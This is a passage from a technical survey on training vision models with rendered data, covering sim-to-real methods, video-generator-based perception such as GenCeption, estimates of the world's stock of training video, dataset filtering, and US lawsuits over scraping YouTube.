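L = L_task + λ·Σ p_old·log(p_old/p_new),

where p_old and p_new are the two sets of probabilities and the sum runs over the classes. Suppose there are only two classes and the copy gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the network in training gives the same answer, the sum is 0. If it gives 0.5 and 0.5, the sum is 0.19, and if it reverses the two numbers, the sum is 0.83. This calculation uses only renders, so the method needs no photographs beyond those used in pretraining. The choice of λ made little difference: between 0.01 and 1, accuracy stayed between 58.5 and 60.1 per cent.

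The "automated" part of ASG is a small network that sets a separate learning rate for each group of layers. It added only about one point, so most of the improvement came from the penalty.

A year later, the same group replaced this penalty in *Contrastive Syn-to-Real Generalization*, or CSG. Its aim was to stop features from bunching together, as they do in networks trained on renders. For each render, Chen and colleagues compute a feature vector z with the network in training. The frozen copy supplies a vector z⁺ for the same render and vectors z⁻ for other renders. The added loss is

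−log[ exp(z·z⁺/τ) / (exp(z·z⁺/τ) + Σ exp(z·z⁻/τ)) ], with τ = 0.07.

The loss falls when z moves towards the original network's features for the same image or away from the features of other images. Suppose z·z⁺ is 0.9 and there is one other image. If z·z⁻ is also 0.9, the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If z·z⁻ drops to 0.8, the loss is 0.21, so even a small separation lowers it substantially.

CSG scored 64.1 per cent on VisDA-17, three points above ASG, but the new loss probably doesn't account for the whole gain. A simpler version of CSG, trained without random changes to the images, scored 60.9 per cent, about the same as ASG. Adding those changes raised the score to 62.9 per cent, and the rest of the gain came from applying the loss at two depths in the network and giving more weight to important parts of the image.

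### The same game frames with better starting networks

ASG and CSG both preserve the features of a network pretrained on ImageNet. Researchers have since gained much more by starting with better features. They now often use vision foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of images for reuse in many tasks. One of these, DINOv2, learned from 142 million unlabeled images.

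In *Stronger, Fewer, & Superior*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared five such models by training each on the labelled GTA V frames and measuring its mIoU on Cityscapes. They either froze the pretrained network and trained only the layers that label pixels, fine-tuned everything, or used their own method, Rein.

| Starting network | What it learned to do in pretraining | Frozen | Fully fine-tuned | Rein |
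|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | Fill in hidden parts of images | 43.3 | 53.7 | 55.0 |
| CLIP | Match images to captions | 53.7 | 51.3 | 57.1 |
| SAM | Outline objects | 57.0 | 57.6 | 59.6 |
| EVA02 | Fill in hidden parts, using CLIP's features | 56.5 | 62.1 | 65.3 |
| DINOv2 | Produce consistent features without labels | 63.3 | 63.7 | 66.4 |

With the pretrained networks frozen, the scores span about 20 points, although every model learned the task from the same renders. *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (Bai, Zhuge and colleagues, 2026) lists scores between 31.8 and 49.5 for older ResNet networks, all from methods designed to improve transfer. Frozen DINOv2 beats the best of these by almost 14 points without any such method. But frozen MAE does worse than several of them, so a large network pretrained on real images isn't always a good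 starting point.

Rein corrects the features between the frozen layers, using about 100 learned vectors, called tokens, for each layer. It compares the features of each image patch with the tokens and uses the similarities to compute a correction, which it adds before the next layer. One token stands for "no change", so patches with good features can pass through almost unchanged. The additions amount to about 1 per cent of the network's weights. Wei and colleagues found that full fine-tuning fitted the game frames more closely than Rein did but scored lower on real streets, which is consistent with the extra freedom mostly helping the network learn the look of the game.

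A later paper, *SoMA* (Yun, Chae and colleagues, 2024), tests more directly whether it matters which knowledge is kept. It splits each weight matrix of DINOv2 into components ordered by how strongly they affect the output. Removing the weakest components mainly harmed the recognition of fine distinctions, such as dog breeds, while the strongest ones seemed to hold more general knowledge. Yun and colleagues then trained on GTA V and averaged the scores on three real street datasets. Adjusting the weakest components gave 67.7, adjusting the same number of the strongest ones gave 66.1, and full fine-tuning gave 64.4, or 65.0 with the early layers frozen. The forgetting explanation predicts this order, although the differences are much smaller than those on VisDA-17. Full fine-tuning does only moderate harm to a network like DINOv2, at least at the low learning rates that researchers now use.

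Better renders still help when the starting network is good. With the same network and training settings, SoMA scored 71.8 on Cityscapes after training on GTA V alone, 73.2 with SYNTHIA added, and 77.3 with a third rendered set, UrbanSyn, which has only 7,539 images. Using a larger version of DINOv2 and averaging predictions over several rescaled and flipped copies of each test image raised the score to 80.4. Even with that larger network completely frozen, training on the three rendered sets gave a score of 76.1.

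Progress with GTA V alone seems to have slowed. SoMA scored 71.8 in 2024, *Rein++* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.9, and the 2026 method by Bai and colleagues, which combines frozen CLIP and DINOv2 features, scored 71.3. Training details also affect such comparisons. The frozen DINOv2 network scored 63.3 in the first Rein paper and 68.1 in *Rein++*.

Real street images bring larger gains. Adding Cityscapes photographs without their labels raised the Rein++ score from 71.9 to 78.2. The original Rein scored 78.4 after training on three rendered sets, and 82.5 after further training on one-sixteenth of the labelled Cityscapes training set, about 186 photographs. A network trained on all 2,975 would probably do at least as well, which suggests a remaining sim-to-real gap of four points or more. DINOv2's pretraining images probably include many streets too, so a network built on it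 and trained "without real street scenes" has probably still seen some without labels.

### Marigold and Depth Anything V2

Image generators are another source of features that work on photographs. To produce a convincing picture of a room, a generator has to place walls and furniture in plausible positions, which requires some information about depth. Marigold (2024) fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on rendered images with exact depth. The fine-tuned model takes a photograph as an extra input and produces a depth map by denoising. It learns to output depth maps from the renders, but most of what it has learned about real scenes comes from the generator's pretraining.

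Depth Anything V2 (2024) uses real photographs differently, through pseudo-labelling. A large teacher network was first trained on renders, whose depth labels are exact even around thin objects. The teacher then estimated depth for millions of unlabelled photographs, and smaller student networks learned from those estimates. The students therefore train on the kind of image they will be used on, but they can also copy the teacher's mistakes. The teacher was built on DINOv2, which was itself pretrained on real images.

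Newer models have overtaken Marigold and Depth Anything V2 for video. Those two treat each frame separately, so their depth estimates can flicker, while Depth Anything 3 (2025), D4RT (2025) and VGGT-Ω (2026) use several views or frames together. Fine-tuned generators have also improved. On one test of surface direction, Lotus-2 had an average error of 30.3 degrees, compared with 33.5 for a later version of Marigold that needs only one denoising step. Lotus-2 starts from a much larger image generator.

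### GenCeption

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to a video generator in *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners*. Their Google DeepMind system, GenCeption, starts with the 1.3-billion-weight and 14-billion-weight versions of Wan 2.1. Wan normally takes 50 denoising steps, but GenCeption runs the denoising network only once, on the latent of the input video with the noise level set to zero. A text prompt names the desired output, such as depth, and Wan's decoder turns the result into frames.

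Wang and colleagues write most outputs as ordinary colour video so that they can reuse the decoder. For depth, they divide each distance by the scene's median distance to get d, then set the brightness to α·log(d + 1), limited to between 0 and 1. If the median is 10 metres and α is 0.5, a point 10 metres away gets a brightness of 0.35, a point 40 metres away gets 0.80, and anything beyond about 64 metres gets 1. Nearby distances therefore use more of the range. They store surface direction in the three colour channels and encode camera movement as a special pattern of colours. Only the positions of body joints need a separate output.

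The main training set has 7,500 rendered clips of people. Wang and colleagues combined 800 human models with 200 recorded motions and rendered them in Blender, using varied cameras and either full 3D scenes or panoramic images as backgrounds. For depth, they added three existing rendered sets. Only one task, outlining the object a sentence describes, used real training data.

They compared Wan with two other pretrained video networks by fine-tuning all three on the same 7,500 clips. VideoMAE V2 had learned to fill in hidden parts of videos, and V-JEPA had learned to predict the features of hidden parts. The table gives the average depth error as a fraction of the true depth. KITTI and ETH3D consist of real images, while Sintel is the rendered film. The frame counts exclude frames used in pretraining.

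| Model | Weights | Training frames | KITTI | ETH3D | Sintel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA, people only | 0.6 billion | 0.9 million | 0.226 | 0.196 | 0.422 |
| VideoMAE V2, people only | 1 billion | 0.9 million | 0.105 | 0.099 | 0.260 |
| Small GenCeption, people only | 1.3 billion | 0.9 million | 0.099 | 0.068 | 0.201 |
| Large GenCeption, people only | 14 billion | 0.9 million | 0.060 | 0.039 | 0.181 |
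| Large GenCeption, all four rendered sets | 14 billion | 1.2 million | 0.048 | 0.037 | 0.130 |
| Depth Anything 3 | 1.15 billion | 200 million | 0.059 | 0.028 | 0.201 |
| D4RT | 1 billion | 86 million | 0.055 | 0.045 | 0.148 |
| VGGT-Ω | 1 billion | 600 million | 0.041 | 0.016 | 0.145 |

The large model's error of 6 per cent on KITTI is the most striking result, because the model was trained only on clips of people and can't have learned much about streets from them. The figure with all four rendered sets is less informative for KITTI, because one of the added sets, Virtual KITTI, imitates the test streets.

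Wan did better than VideoMAE V2 and V-JEPA on all three tests. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that learning to generate video is better pretraining than learning to fill in hidden parts of a video. The comparison is only suggestive, since the networks also differ in size and training videos. In the comparison closest in size, the small GenCeption model clearly beat VideoMAE V2 on ETH3D but only narrowly on KITTI.

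GenCeption also did well on other tasks. Its best average error in surface direction on Sintel was 29.3 degrees, slightly lower than Lotus-2's. On a real dataset of people, it was 11.0 degrees, compared with 12.1 for Sapiens, a specialised model. Its error in locating body joints in 3D was 71.8 millimetres, against 72.6 for the best of three specialised models. It estimated the camera's path on Sintel more accurately than the models it was compared with, but its error in the camera's rotation was more than three times D4RT's.

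VGGT-Ω is more accurate than GenCeption on both real depth tests, and its ETH3D error is less than half of GenCeption's. Wang and colleagues' own results therefore don't support their description of GenCeption as the best model across all benchmarks. Training one model on several tasks also raised the depth error on Sintel from 0.130 to 0.156, and adding the body-joint task severely harmed joint estimation and made some other outputs worse.

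The claim that GenCeption needs 7 to 500 times less training data than its rivals is also doubtful at the lower end. By frame count, it used about 70 times less than D4RT and 490 times less than VGGT-Ω, and nothing in those counts gives a factor of 7. The comparison covers only fine-tuning. That is reasonable in itself, because the rivals also start from pretrained networks, but Wan is much larger than those networks, and most of what GenCeption learned about real video comes from Wan's pretraining.

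Wang and colleagues show clips in which GenCeption, trained on rendered people, produces plausible outputs for animals and human-like robots, including details as fine as a cat's whiskers. It also handles several people at once, although each training clip shows only one. These examples are impressive, but the paper gives no error rate for animals or robots, so readers can't tell how often the model fails on them. The KITTI result is stronger evidence that the model works on subjects missing from the renders.

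### Could renders replace the real pretraining data?

GenCeption shows that a small number of renders can be enough to teach a task to a network that has already learned from a vast amount of real video. It doesn't show that renders could replace that real video, and one of its experiments suggests they couldn't. When Wang and colleagues started with random weights, the model hardly improved during training, and the more pretrained layers they kept, the better it did. However, 7,500 clips are far too few to train a network of that size from scratch, so the experiment doesn't rule out success with millions of varied renders.

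A direct test is to pretrain one network on renders and an identical one on real footage, then compare them after the same fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues ran a test of this kind on action recognition, and pretraining on renders matched pretraining on real clips on only some datasets.

*Learning Video Representations without Natural Videos* (2024) used much simpler clips for pretraining, showing program-drawn shapes that move, accelerate and deform but are not meant to look like real scenes. A VideoMAE network pretrained on these clips, then fine-tuned on real action clips from the UCF101 dataset, closed 97 per cent of the gap between no pretraining and pretraining on natural video. This suggests that a network can learn much of what is useful about motion without real footage.

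But the natural videos in that comparison came from UCF101 itself, which has only about 13,000 clips. The networks behind the strongest results above learned from far larger collections, which are much harder to match. The network could also learn what real scenes look like while it was fine-tuned on real clips. GenCeption couldn't do this in its depth training, so anything it had learned about how real streets look had to come from Wan.

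## Is there a shortage of video to train on?

GenCeption's knowledge of real scenes came mostly from Wan, which had learned it from a vast collection of filmed video. Developers are not close to running out of filmed video by volume alone, but only a small part of the world's video is good enough to train on, and US courts are now considering whether developers may download it. If developers did run out, rendering more video would be an obvious next step.

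### How much video exists

In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the internet holds about 10 trillion seconds of video, or 2.8 billion hours. Most of that figure comes from YouTube. Other researchers had estimated that the site holds around 14 billion videos with an average length of 615 seconds, which comes to 8.6 trillion seconds. The true total for the internet could be well above 10 trillion seconds, because Epoch AI assumed that other sites add little. It based this on YouTube's 7 per cent share of all internet traffic, which is weak evidence. Traffic depends on what people watch, while the stock includes videos nobody watches, and a 7 per cent share leaves room for other large video sites.

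YouTube's collection has also grown since then. The company said in April 2025 that people had uploaded more than 20 billion videos. At the same average length, that would be about 12 trillion seconds, though the spread of very short clips has probably lowered the average.

Epoch AI wanted to know how much this video could add to the text that language models train on, so it needed a common unit. It used the token, the small piece of text that a language model processes, which corresponds to about 0.8 English words. To convert images, it took a compression network that describes a picture with 32 tokens of its own. Each of those is a choice among 2,048 possibilities, which is 11 bits of information. A typical text token is a choice among about 65,000, or 16 bits. One picture is therefore worth 32 × 11/16 = 22 text tokens. Epoch AI used the same figure for a second of video, and put the number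 of images at about 10 trillion as well. The sum is then

(10 trillion + 10 trillion) × 22 = 440 trillion tokens,

which it rounded to 400 trillion. (The image count comes from an estimate that people take about a trillion photographs a year, many of which probably never leave a phone.)

The figure of 22 tokens per image or second is very uncertain. Epoch AI gave a range of 2 to 290, which it called "an extremely rough guess". That range puts the total between 40 trillion and 5.8 quadrillion tokens. An earlier Epoch AI paper from the same year, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), used roughly 30 tokens, which would make the total 600 trillion.

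A video generator uses far more tokens than any of these. Wan's denoising network merges each 2 by 2 block of positions in the latent into one token, so the 21 by 90 by 160 grid for an 81-frame clip at 1280 by 720 pixels becomes 21 × 45 × 80 = 75,600 tokens. The clip lasts about five seconds at Wan's 16 frames a second, so each second takes about 15,000 tokens. The table applies several such rates to the same 10 trillion seconds of video, leaving out the images.

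| Rate | Tokens per second | Tokens in 10 trillion seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, lowest | 2 | 20 trillion |
| Epoch AI, central | 22 | 220 trillion |
| Epoch AI, highest | 290 | 2.9 quadrillion |
| Meta's Movie Gen, 768 by 768 pixels | 4,600 | 46 quadrillion |
| Wan, 832 by 480 pixels | 6,500 | 65 quadrillion |
| Wan, 1280 by 720 pixels | 15,000 | 150 quadrillion |

Switching from Epoch AI's central rate to Wan's highest multiplies the stock in tokens by almost 700, but the amount of footage stays the same. The increase is misleading because Wan's tokens mainly measure how much computation a clip needs. In the two Wan rows, the same clip has more than twice as many tokens at the higher resolution, though it shows the same events. Epoch AI's rate is meant to measure how much information a clip contains. Neighbouring frames repeat most of their information, so a second of high-definition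 video takes up less than 0.3 megabytes (about 1 gigabyte an hour), while one high-resolution photograph takes up about 2 megabytes.

Claims that video amounts to quadrillions of tokens therefore mean little without the amount of video each token represents. Hours of footage are a safer measure for someone training a video generator, because they don't depend on the network that converts the video into tokens.

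### Forecasts of when it will run out

In 2022, researchers at Epoch AI forecast that developers would exhaust the stock of images and video sometime between 2030 and 2060. People still quote this forecast, but it is now mostly of historical interest. In the same work, the researchers predicted that language models would use up all high-quality text by 2024. Villalobos and colleagues moved that date to 2028 because of two findings by other researchers. Carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than books and scientific papers, which raised the estimated stock of good text about fivefold. A model could also train on the same text several times without much harm, which raised the effective stock by another factor of two to five.

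Either finding could apply to video. If better filters make discarded footage usable, or if a generator can learn from the same clip several times, the projected shortage would come years later. Villalobos and colleagues didn't make a new forecast for vision data. They expected text to run short first, partly because images and video are easier to generate, so they concentrated on text.

Epoch AI's most recent estimate is in *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned. It concludes that training data won't run out by 2030, although text written by people might. It estimates that images, video and audio could increase the public stock of data tenfold or more, whereas a year earlier Epoch AI had thought a tripling plausible. Much of that difference may come from the number of tokens assumed per second. The 2025 report doesn't give a separate figure for video.

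The 2025 report also points to possible competition for footage between developers of video generators and developers of general-purpose models. If text does run short, the latter will have a reason to train on much more video, provided that it improves abilities their customers pay for. Both groups would then want the same footage, although training on a video doesn't use it up for anyone else.

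### From raw footage to training clips

An ordinary uploaded video isn't ready for training. It may open with a title card, switch cameras every few seconds, carry subtitles throughout and end on a still picture. A generator trained on such videos would learn to produce these features, so developers cut the footage into single shots and discard most of them.

For its first Cosmos models, from January 2025, NVIDIA started with about 20 million hours of video. It used a network to find the cuts and kept clips of 2 to 60 seconds. It then removed clips with little movement or a jerky camera, clips with text added in editing, and unsuitable types such as game footage. It also removed the 15 per cent that a network rated worst for visual quality. Finally, it grouped clips with nearly the same content and kept only the highest-resolution clip from each group, which removed about 30 per cent of the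 clips. Roughly 100 million clips remained for pretraining, and NVIDIA chose about 10 million better ones for fine-tuning.

Each clip lasted at most 60 seconds, so the 100 million clips add up to at most 1.7 million hours, or 8 per cent of the original footage. At a more likely average of 10 seconds, they would add up to 280,000 hours, or 1.4 per cent. NVIDIA therefore left out at least 92 per cent of its footage and probably much more. The quality and duplicate filters can't account for most of this, since together they would keep about 60 per cent of the clips (0.85 × 0.70). The rest must have been lost in the other steps, or NVIDIA didn't use everything that passed.

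Other developers use similar filters with different settings. For Wan, Alibaba first ran checks that take little compute, looking for text, watermarks, black borders, blur and overexposure, which removed about half of the candidate data. It then sorted the remaining videos by motion. It kept interviews and other nearly still shots but used them less often in training, and it dropped shaky footage. For Movie Gen, a generator from 2024, Meta required videos to be at least 720 pixels in both width and height and cut them into single shots of 4 to 16 seconds.

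Meta also corrected for how often each subject appears. It grouped clips with similar content and drew from each group in proportion to the square root of its size. Suppose one group has a million clips of people talking to a camera and another has 10,000 clips of someone pouring a drink. Without the correction, the generator would train on 100 talking clips for every pouring clip. With it, the ratio is √1,000,000 to √10,000, or 10 to 1. Adding another million talking clips would raise that ratio by only about 40 per cent, so the developer would gain very little from them. More pouring clips would be worth having, because even an enormous collection can be short of particular subjects.

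Very few uploaded videos come with an accurate description of what happens in each shot, but developers use AI models to write captions, so the supply of captions depends mainly on computing time. The exception is the small set of excellent clips that some developers use at the end of training. For Movie Gen, people helped choose those clips and correct their captions, which is much harder to scale up.

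Each developer sets its own filters for "high-quality video", and estimates of the usable total depend heavily on how strict those filters are. In Epoch AI's most generous scenario for 2030, filters remove 80 per cent of all data, close to the 85 per cent that developers discarded when building a well-known collection of web text. If video instead passed at the same rate as in Cosmos, the video part of that scenario would shrink by more than half.

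### Dataset sizes compared with the total

The footage collected to train these generators was a small part of all existing video, even before filtering. The table includes Panda-70M, a public list of 70 million short YouTube clips that many researchers have trained on. The training figures for Movie Gen and Cosmos assume that every clip had the maximum length, so the actual figures are lower.

| Collection | Hours | Share of 10 trillion seconds |
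|---|---|---|
| Panda-70M | 167,000 | 0.006% |
| Movie Gen, about 100 million training clips | up to 440,000 | up to 0.016% |
| Cosmos, 100 million training clips | up to 1.7 million | up to 0.06% |
| Cosmos, raw footage | 20 million | 0.7% |

Newer collections are larger. NVIDIA trained Cosmos-Predict2.5, released later in 2025, on 200 million clips, and the Chinese company StepFun reported 2 billion captioned clips for its generator Step-Video-T2V. If each clip lasted 10 seconds, StepFun's collection would be 0.2 per cent of the total.

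These percentages exaggerate the supply of usable video because they compare filtered clips with unfiltered video. The 10 trillion seconds are about 140 times NVIDIA's raw footage. If NVIDIA's filters kept the same share of those 10 trillion seconds, they would yield about 14 billion clips, only seven times as many as StepFun already has. The yield could be lower, because NVIDIA started with footage of at least 720p, while general uploads include old webcam recordings and slideshows set to music. StepFun's filters may be looser, in which case some of its 2 billion clips would fail NVIDIA's.

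If video datasets grew as fast as language datasets, which have grown 2.7-fold a year according to *AI in 2030*, a sevenfold margin would last about two years. A developer with 2 billion clips would then need 14 billion, and one with Cosmos's 100 million would reach that number in about five years. Video datasets may well grow more slowly, since each clip takes so much computation. Developers can also relax their filters or train on the same clips again, and people keep uploading new video. The calculation still suggests that carefully filtered clips could become scarce for the largest developers around the end of the decade, even if they could download everything. The number of clips in existence is unlikely to limit other developers.

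### The lawsuits over YouTube

YouTube accounts for most of Epoch AI's total, so the supply of training video depends heavily on who may download from YouTube. Public datasets such as Panda-70M and HD-VILA-100M, the older collection Panda-70M draws on, don't remove this dependence. They contain links and timestamps instead of video, so anyone who wants to train on them has to fetch the clips from YouTube.

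In 2025 and 2026, a group of YouTube creators sued several AI developers, accusing them of scraping YouTube videos to train their models. The lead plaintiff in most of the cases is Ted Entertainment, the company behind the channel h3h3 Productions. In *Ted Entertainment Inc. v. Snap* (2026), the creators accuse Snap, the owner of Snapchat, of getting past YouTube's technical protections to collect millions of videos for a generative model. According to ClassAction.org's *Content Creators Claim Snap Wrongfully ‘Scrapes’ Content From YouTube to Train AI*, they say Snap used both HD-VILA-100M and Panda-70M, and they point out that YouTube's terms forbid bulk downloading. Snap's own researchers helped make Panda-70M. The creators make a similar accusation against Apple. They say its researchers disclosed in a paper that they had trained a video model on Panda-70M.

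The central claim in these suits concerns how the companies obtained the videos, and it relies on a US law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). The law distinguishes access controls, such as passwords, which stop people from seeing a work at all, from copy controls, which let people see it but make it hard to save. According to Loeb & Loeb's *UMG Records v. Uncharted Labs Inc* (2026), a law firm's summary of a ruling on AI-generated music, the DMCA bans dealing in tools that defeat either kind of control, but it bans the act of defeating one only if it is an access control.

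YouTube's protections are hard to classify. Anyone can watch a public video without a password, but YouTube doesn't offer the underlying file. It streams the video in pieces that its player reassembles, and protects the process with an encryption technique called a "rolling cipher". The creators say these measures control access to the file. The companies say that a video anyone can watch has no access control, and that YouTube only makes copying harder.

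Apple made this argument in its request to dismiss the case, saying that the videos had been public all along (Chawake, 2026, *Apple's defense in AI lawsuit*). Meta argued the same in a parallel suit, and added that the creators lacked standing because they hadn't shown the real injury that a federal court requires (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026, *Meta seeks dismissal of Ted Entertainment’s DMCA case based on YouTube videos*). Nvidia also explained why Congress might have treated the two kinds differently. If the law banned people from getting past copy controls, they couldn't make the copies that fair use allows (summarised in Law360, *Ted Entertainment, Inc. et al v. Nvidia Corporation*). Amazon, sued over its generator Nova Reel, objected more basically that the creators had failed to connect the model to particular datasets, so their allegations were "entirely speculative" (Law360,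 *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'*).

Judges have so far let at least four of the cases continue:

- **Snap.** Judge André Birotte Jr., in the Central District of California, ruled on 19 August 2026 that Snap must face the claims, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026).
- **ByteDance.** Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled on 2 October in a case about models such as MagicVideo, which MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026) describes. She found it plausible that the creators had suffered harm and that ByteDance had got past at least some of YouTube's protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*.
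- **Apple.** Judge Richard Seeborg allowed the claim over Apple's text-to-video models to proceed on 9 October, as MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026) reported.
- **Runway.** A federal judge in New York refused to dismiss a proposed class action against this video-generation company, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*.

When deciding whether to dismiss a case at this stage, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and considers only whether they would amount to a violation, so none of these rulings is a finding that a company broke the law. The creators still have to prove that each company downloaded their videos and how it did so. The companies can also argue again, with technical evidence, that YouTube has no access controls. But several judges have declined to reject the theory at the start, so a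 developer can no longer treat it as far-fetched.

If the creators eventually win, downloading from YouTube without permission could be illegal in the United States even if courts decide that training is fair use, because the violation would have happened when the developer downloaded the file. If the companies win, they would still be subject to YouTube's terms of service and might face ordinary copyright claims.

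### Who already has the video

A legal barrier around YouTube would affect developers very unequally. Google owns the site, so it can train on the videos without defeating any protections. It confirmed in 2025 that it trains AI models on some of them. If Epoch AI's estimate is about right, Google potentially has access to most of the world's public video, though its agreements with uploaders may prevent it from using all of it.

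ByteDance has TikTok, Meta has Facebook and Instagram, and Snap has Snapchat. Rivals also have little access to the videos on these services. Runway and university groups have no comparable service. If the creators' allegations are true, though, even companies with huge video services got training data from YouTube. One possible reason is that their own footage was too narrow, since much of it is short vertical clips filmed on phones. Another is convenience, since Panda-70M was ready to use and training on a public dataset lets researchers compare their results with other people's.

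The world is therefore not running out of video for now. Good clips are scarce in some cases, depending on the subject and how strict the filters are. The most serious problem is a shortage of footage that a particular developer may lawfully use. This shortage could arrive quickly, because a single appeal ruling could put most of the known stock off limits to everyone without a licence or a video platform. A developer in that position would mainly be choosing between rendering video and paying for a licence. Google has billions of hours of footage, so it has much less reason to render video for volume. It would need to want something from renders that its footage doesn't contain.

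## What does existing video lack?

An uploaded clip rarely comes with a record of where the camera was, how the scene looked from the other side, what the walls are made of or, if the clip shows a game, which keys the player pressed. More footage of the same kind wouldn't supply this information, so the argument for rendering applies even to a developer with as much video as Google. The strength of that argument depends on how well software can infer the missing information from the pixels, which varies greatly with the type of information.

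### Where the camera was

A generator that lets users direct the camera is usually trained on clips with a known camera pose at every frame. For filmed clips, developers compute the pose with structure from motion. The software finds the same physical points, such as the corner of a window, in several frames, then searches for the camera poses and point positions that best fit where the points appear.

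The method fails when frames have too few points in common. Suppose a camera with a 60-degree field of view turns 90 degrees in a quarter of a second while filming at 24 frames a second. It turns 15 degrees between frames, so each point stays in view for about four frames. If the shutter is open for half of that time, the camera turns 7.5 degrees during each exposure and blurs each point across about an eighth of the frame's width, or 160 of 1,280 pixels. The software then has few points to match and can't locate them precisely. Moving people and vehicles cause further errors because the basic method assumes that the points are stationary.

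Even perfect matches leave the scale unknown. A point 1 metre to the right and 5 metres away appears in the same place as a point 2 metres to the right and 10 metres away. A short move through a small room can therefore produce the same images as a longer move through a larger one.

Developers tend to discard clips when pose estimation fails, as Tencent's team did for *Hy-Nomas*. The remaining clips probably show mostly slow, smooth camera moves, so a generator's training data includes few fast moves with correct labels. Small errors also matter when a model generates a long video piece by piece. *Matrix-Game 4.0* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) warns that errors in estimated poses can add up until the scene collapses.

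Better estimators, such as GenCeption, weaken this argument because they can reduce the number of renders that a video generator needs. But GenCeption itself learned to estimate camera movement by training on rendered clips.

### The same moment from several places

An ordinary clip shows each moment from one position. To learn how a moving scene looks from other positions, a model needs footage from several cameras filming at once. Some laboratories have recorded such footage. Panoptic Studio, for example, provides 31 viewpoints spread over a dome, and Human3.6M provides four. Bai, Xia and colleagues (2024) argue in *SynCamMaster* that these fixed positions make it hard for a model to learn to generate video from any others.

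SynCamMaster takes a text prompt and several camera poses, and generates one video for each camera, all showing the same event. For its training data, Bai and colleagues chose 500 locations in Unreal Engine and placed one or two moving people or animals in each, chosen from 70 models. They put 36 cameras at random positions between 3.5 and 9 metres from the centre of each scene and rendered 100 frames from each, producing 18,000 synchronised clips in total.

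They started with a pretrained text-to-video model, froze it, and added two parts to each of its blocks. A small camera encoder E turns the 12 numbers that describe a pose (nine for rotation and three for position) into a vector, which it adds to the features F of that camera's video. An attention layer A then lets the features for each camera draw on those for the others at the same frame. For camera i, with pose cᵢ, the calculation is

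Fᵢ′ = Fᵢ + E(cᵢ), then output = Fᵢ′ + P(A(F₁′, …, Fₙ′)ᵢ),

where P is a linear layer. E and P both start at zero, so the model begins training with exactly the behaviour of the original. Bai and colleagues began with cameras at most 60 degrees apart and gradually raised the limit to 120. Without this gradual increase, the model didn't follow the requested poses when the cameras were far apart.

The training data included real videos as well as renders. Some came from DL3DV-10K, a set of about 10,000 real videos with estimated camera poses, whose frames were treated as if different cameras had taken them. Others were 12,000 ordinary videos filmed with a still camera. The table shows what each source added. Matched pixels are those that an image-matching network can pair between two views of the same moment, so more is better.

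| Training data | FVD | Matched pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Renders only | 1,971 | 460,500 |
| Renders and DL3DV-10K frames | 1,655 | 533,000 |
| Renders and ordinary video | 1,608 | 471,900 |
| All three | 1,401 | 527,100 |

The model trained only on renders kept its views consistent for scenes like the rendered ones. It did much worse on other prompts, and in one example a girl's arms were in different positions in the two views. Real footage with estimated poses improved the match between views more than ordinary video did, so the model can learn some of the geometry without renders. But frames taken at different times can replace simultaneous views only if nothing moves, so DL3DV-10K can't show the model how a moving subject, such as a walking dog, looks from two sides at once.

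SynCamMaster still makes mistakes in complex scenes. For example, the plates and bowls on a table may change from one viewpoint to another. It also generates hands poorly, as does the model it was built on.

### Re-filming a real clip

The same group then trained *ReCamMaster* (Bai, Xia and colleagues, 2025), a model that takes an existing video and a new camera path and generates the scene as if someone had filmed it along that path. Each training example needs two videos of the same event, one as the input and the other as the correct answer.

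They built 13,600 moving scenes from 40 environments, 70 characters and about 100 animations, and filmed each with 10 synchronised cameras to produce 136,000 videos. The 122,000 camera paths include turns, straight moves, arcs and smoothed random routes. The camera moves at a constant speed on half of the paths. On the other half its speed varies, and by frame i of f it has covered a fraction (1 − e^(−a·i/f))/(1 − e^(−a)) of the path. With a = 3, for instance, it covers 82 per cent of the distance in the first half of the clip.

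ReCamMaster also builds on a pretrained text-to-video model. It converts the input video into tokens and places them before the noisy tokens of the new video, as if the two were one clip of twice the length. The attention layers compare all these tokens, so any part of the new video can use information from any part of the original. Doubling the number of tokens roughly quadruples the computation in these layers. Bai and colleagues trained only the attention layers and the camera encoder. During training, they also added moderate noise to the input video to reduce the difference between rendered and real inputs.

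An exact label isn't much use as an input if users can't supply it. The model receives the new camera path but not the path of the input video. The renderer records both paths exactly, but a user with a phone clip would have to estimate the original one, and Bai and colleagues judged such estimates too unreliable. They left out focal length for the same reason.

The model was tested on 1,000 real clips from WebVid, a collection of web videos, using ten simple camera paths. The table compares it with GCD, DaS and Trajectory-Attention, and with two weaker versions of itself. GCD was trained on Kubric renders. DaS and Trajectory-Attention don't need synchronised videos, because they track points in 3D through the input clip and use the tracks to guide a generator.

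| System | FVD | Camera rotation error | Matched pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCD | 367 | 2.27 | 639,000 |
| Trajectory-Attention | 276 | 2.18 | 619,000 |
| DaS | 160 | 1.45 | 634,000 |
| ReCamMaster, simpler renders | 179 | 1.98 | 863,000 |
| ReCamMaster, input video stacked as extra channels | 188 | 1.28 | 521,000 |
| ReCamMaster | 123 | 1.22 | 906,000 |

The simpler renders came from one environment, with 500 scenes and only 20 hand-made camera paths. Replacing them with the full dataset cut the rotation error by 38 per cent but raised the number of matched pixels by only 5 per cent. Variety in the renders therefore mattered much more for following a new camera path than for synchronising the new video with the input video. Synchronisation depended mainly on how the model received the input video. When Bai and colleagues stacked the input with the new video as extra channels, as GCD does,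 matched pixels fell by more than 40 per cent, and some results looked like the Unreal renders even though the input was real footage.

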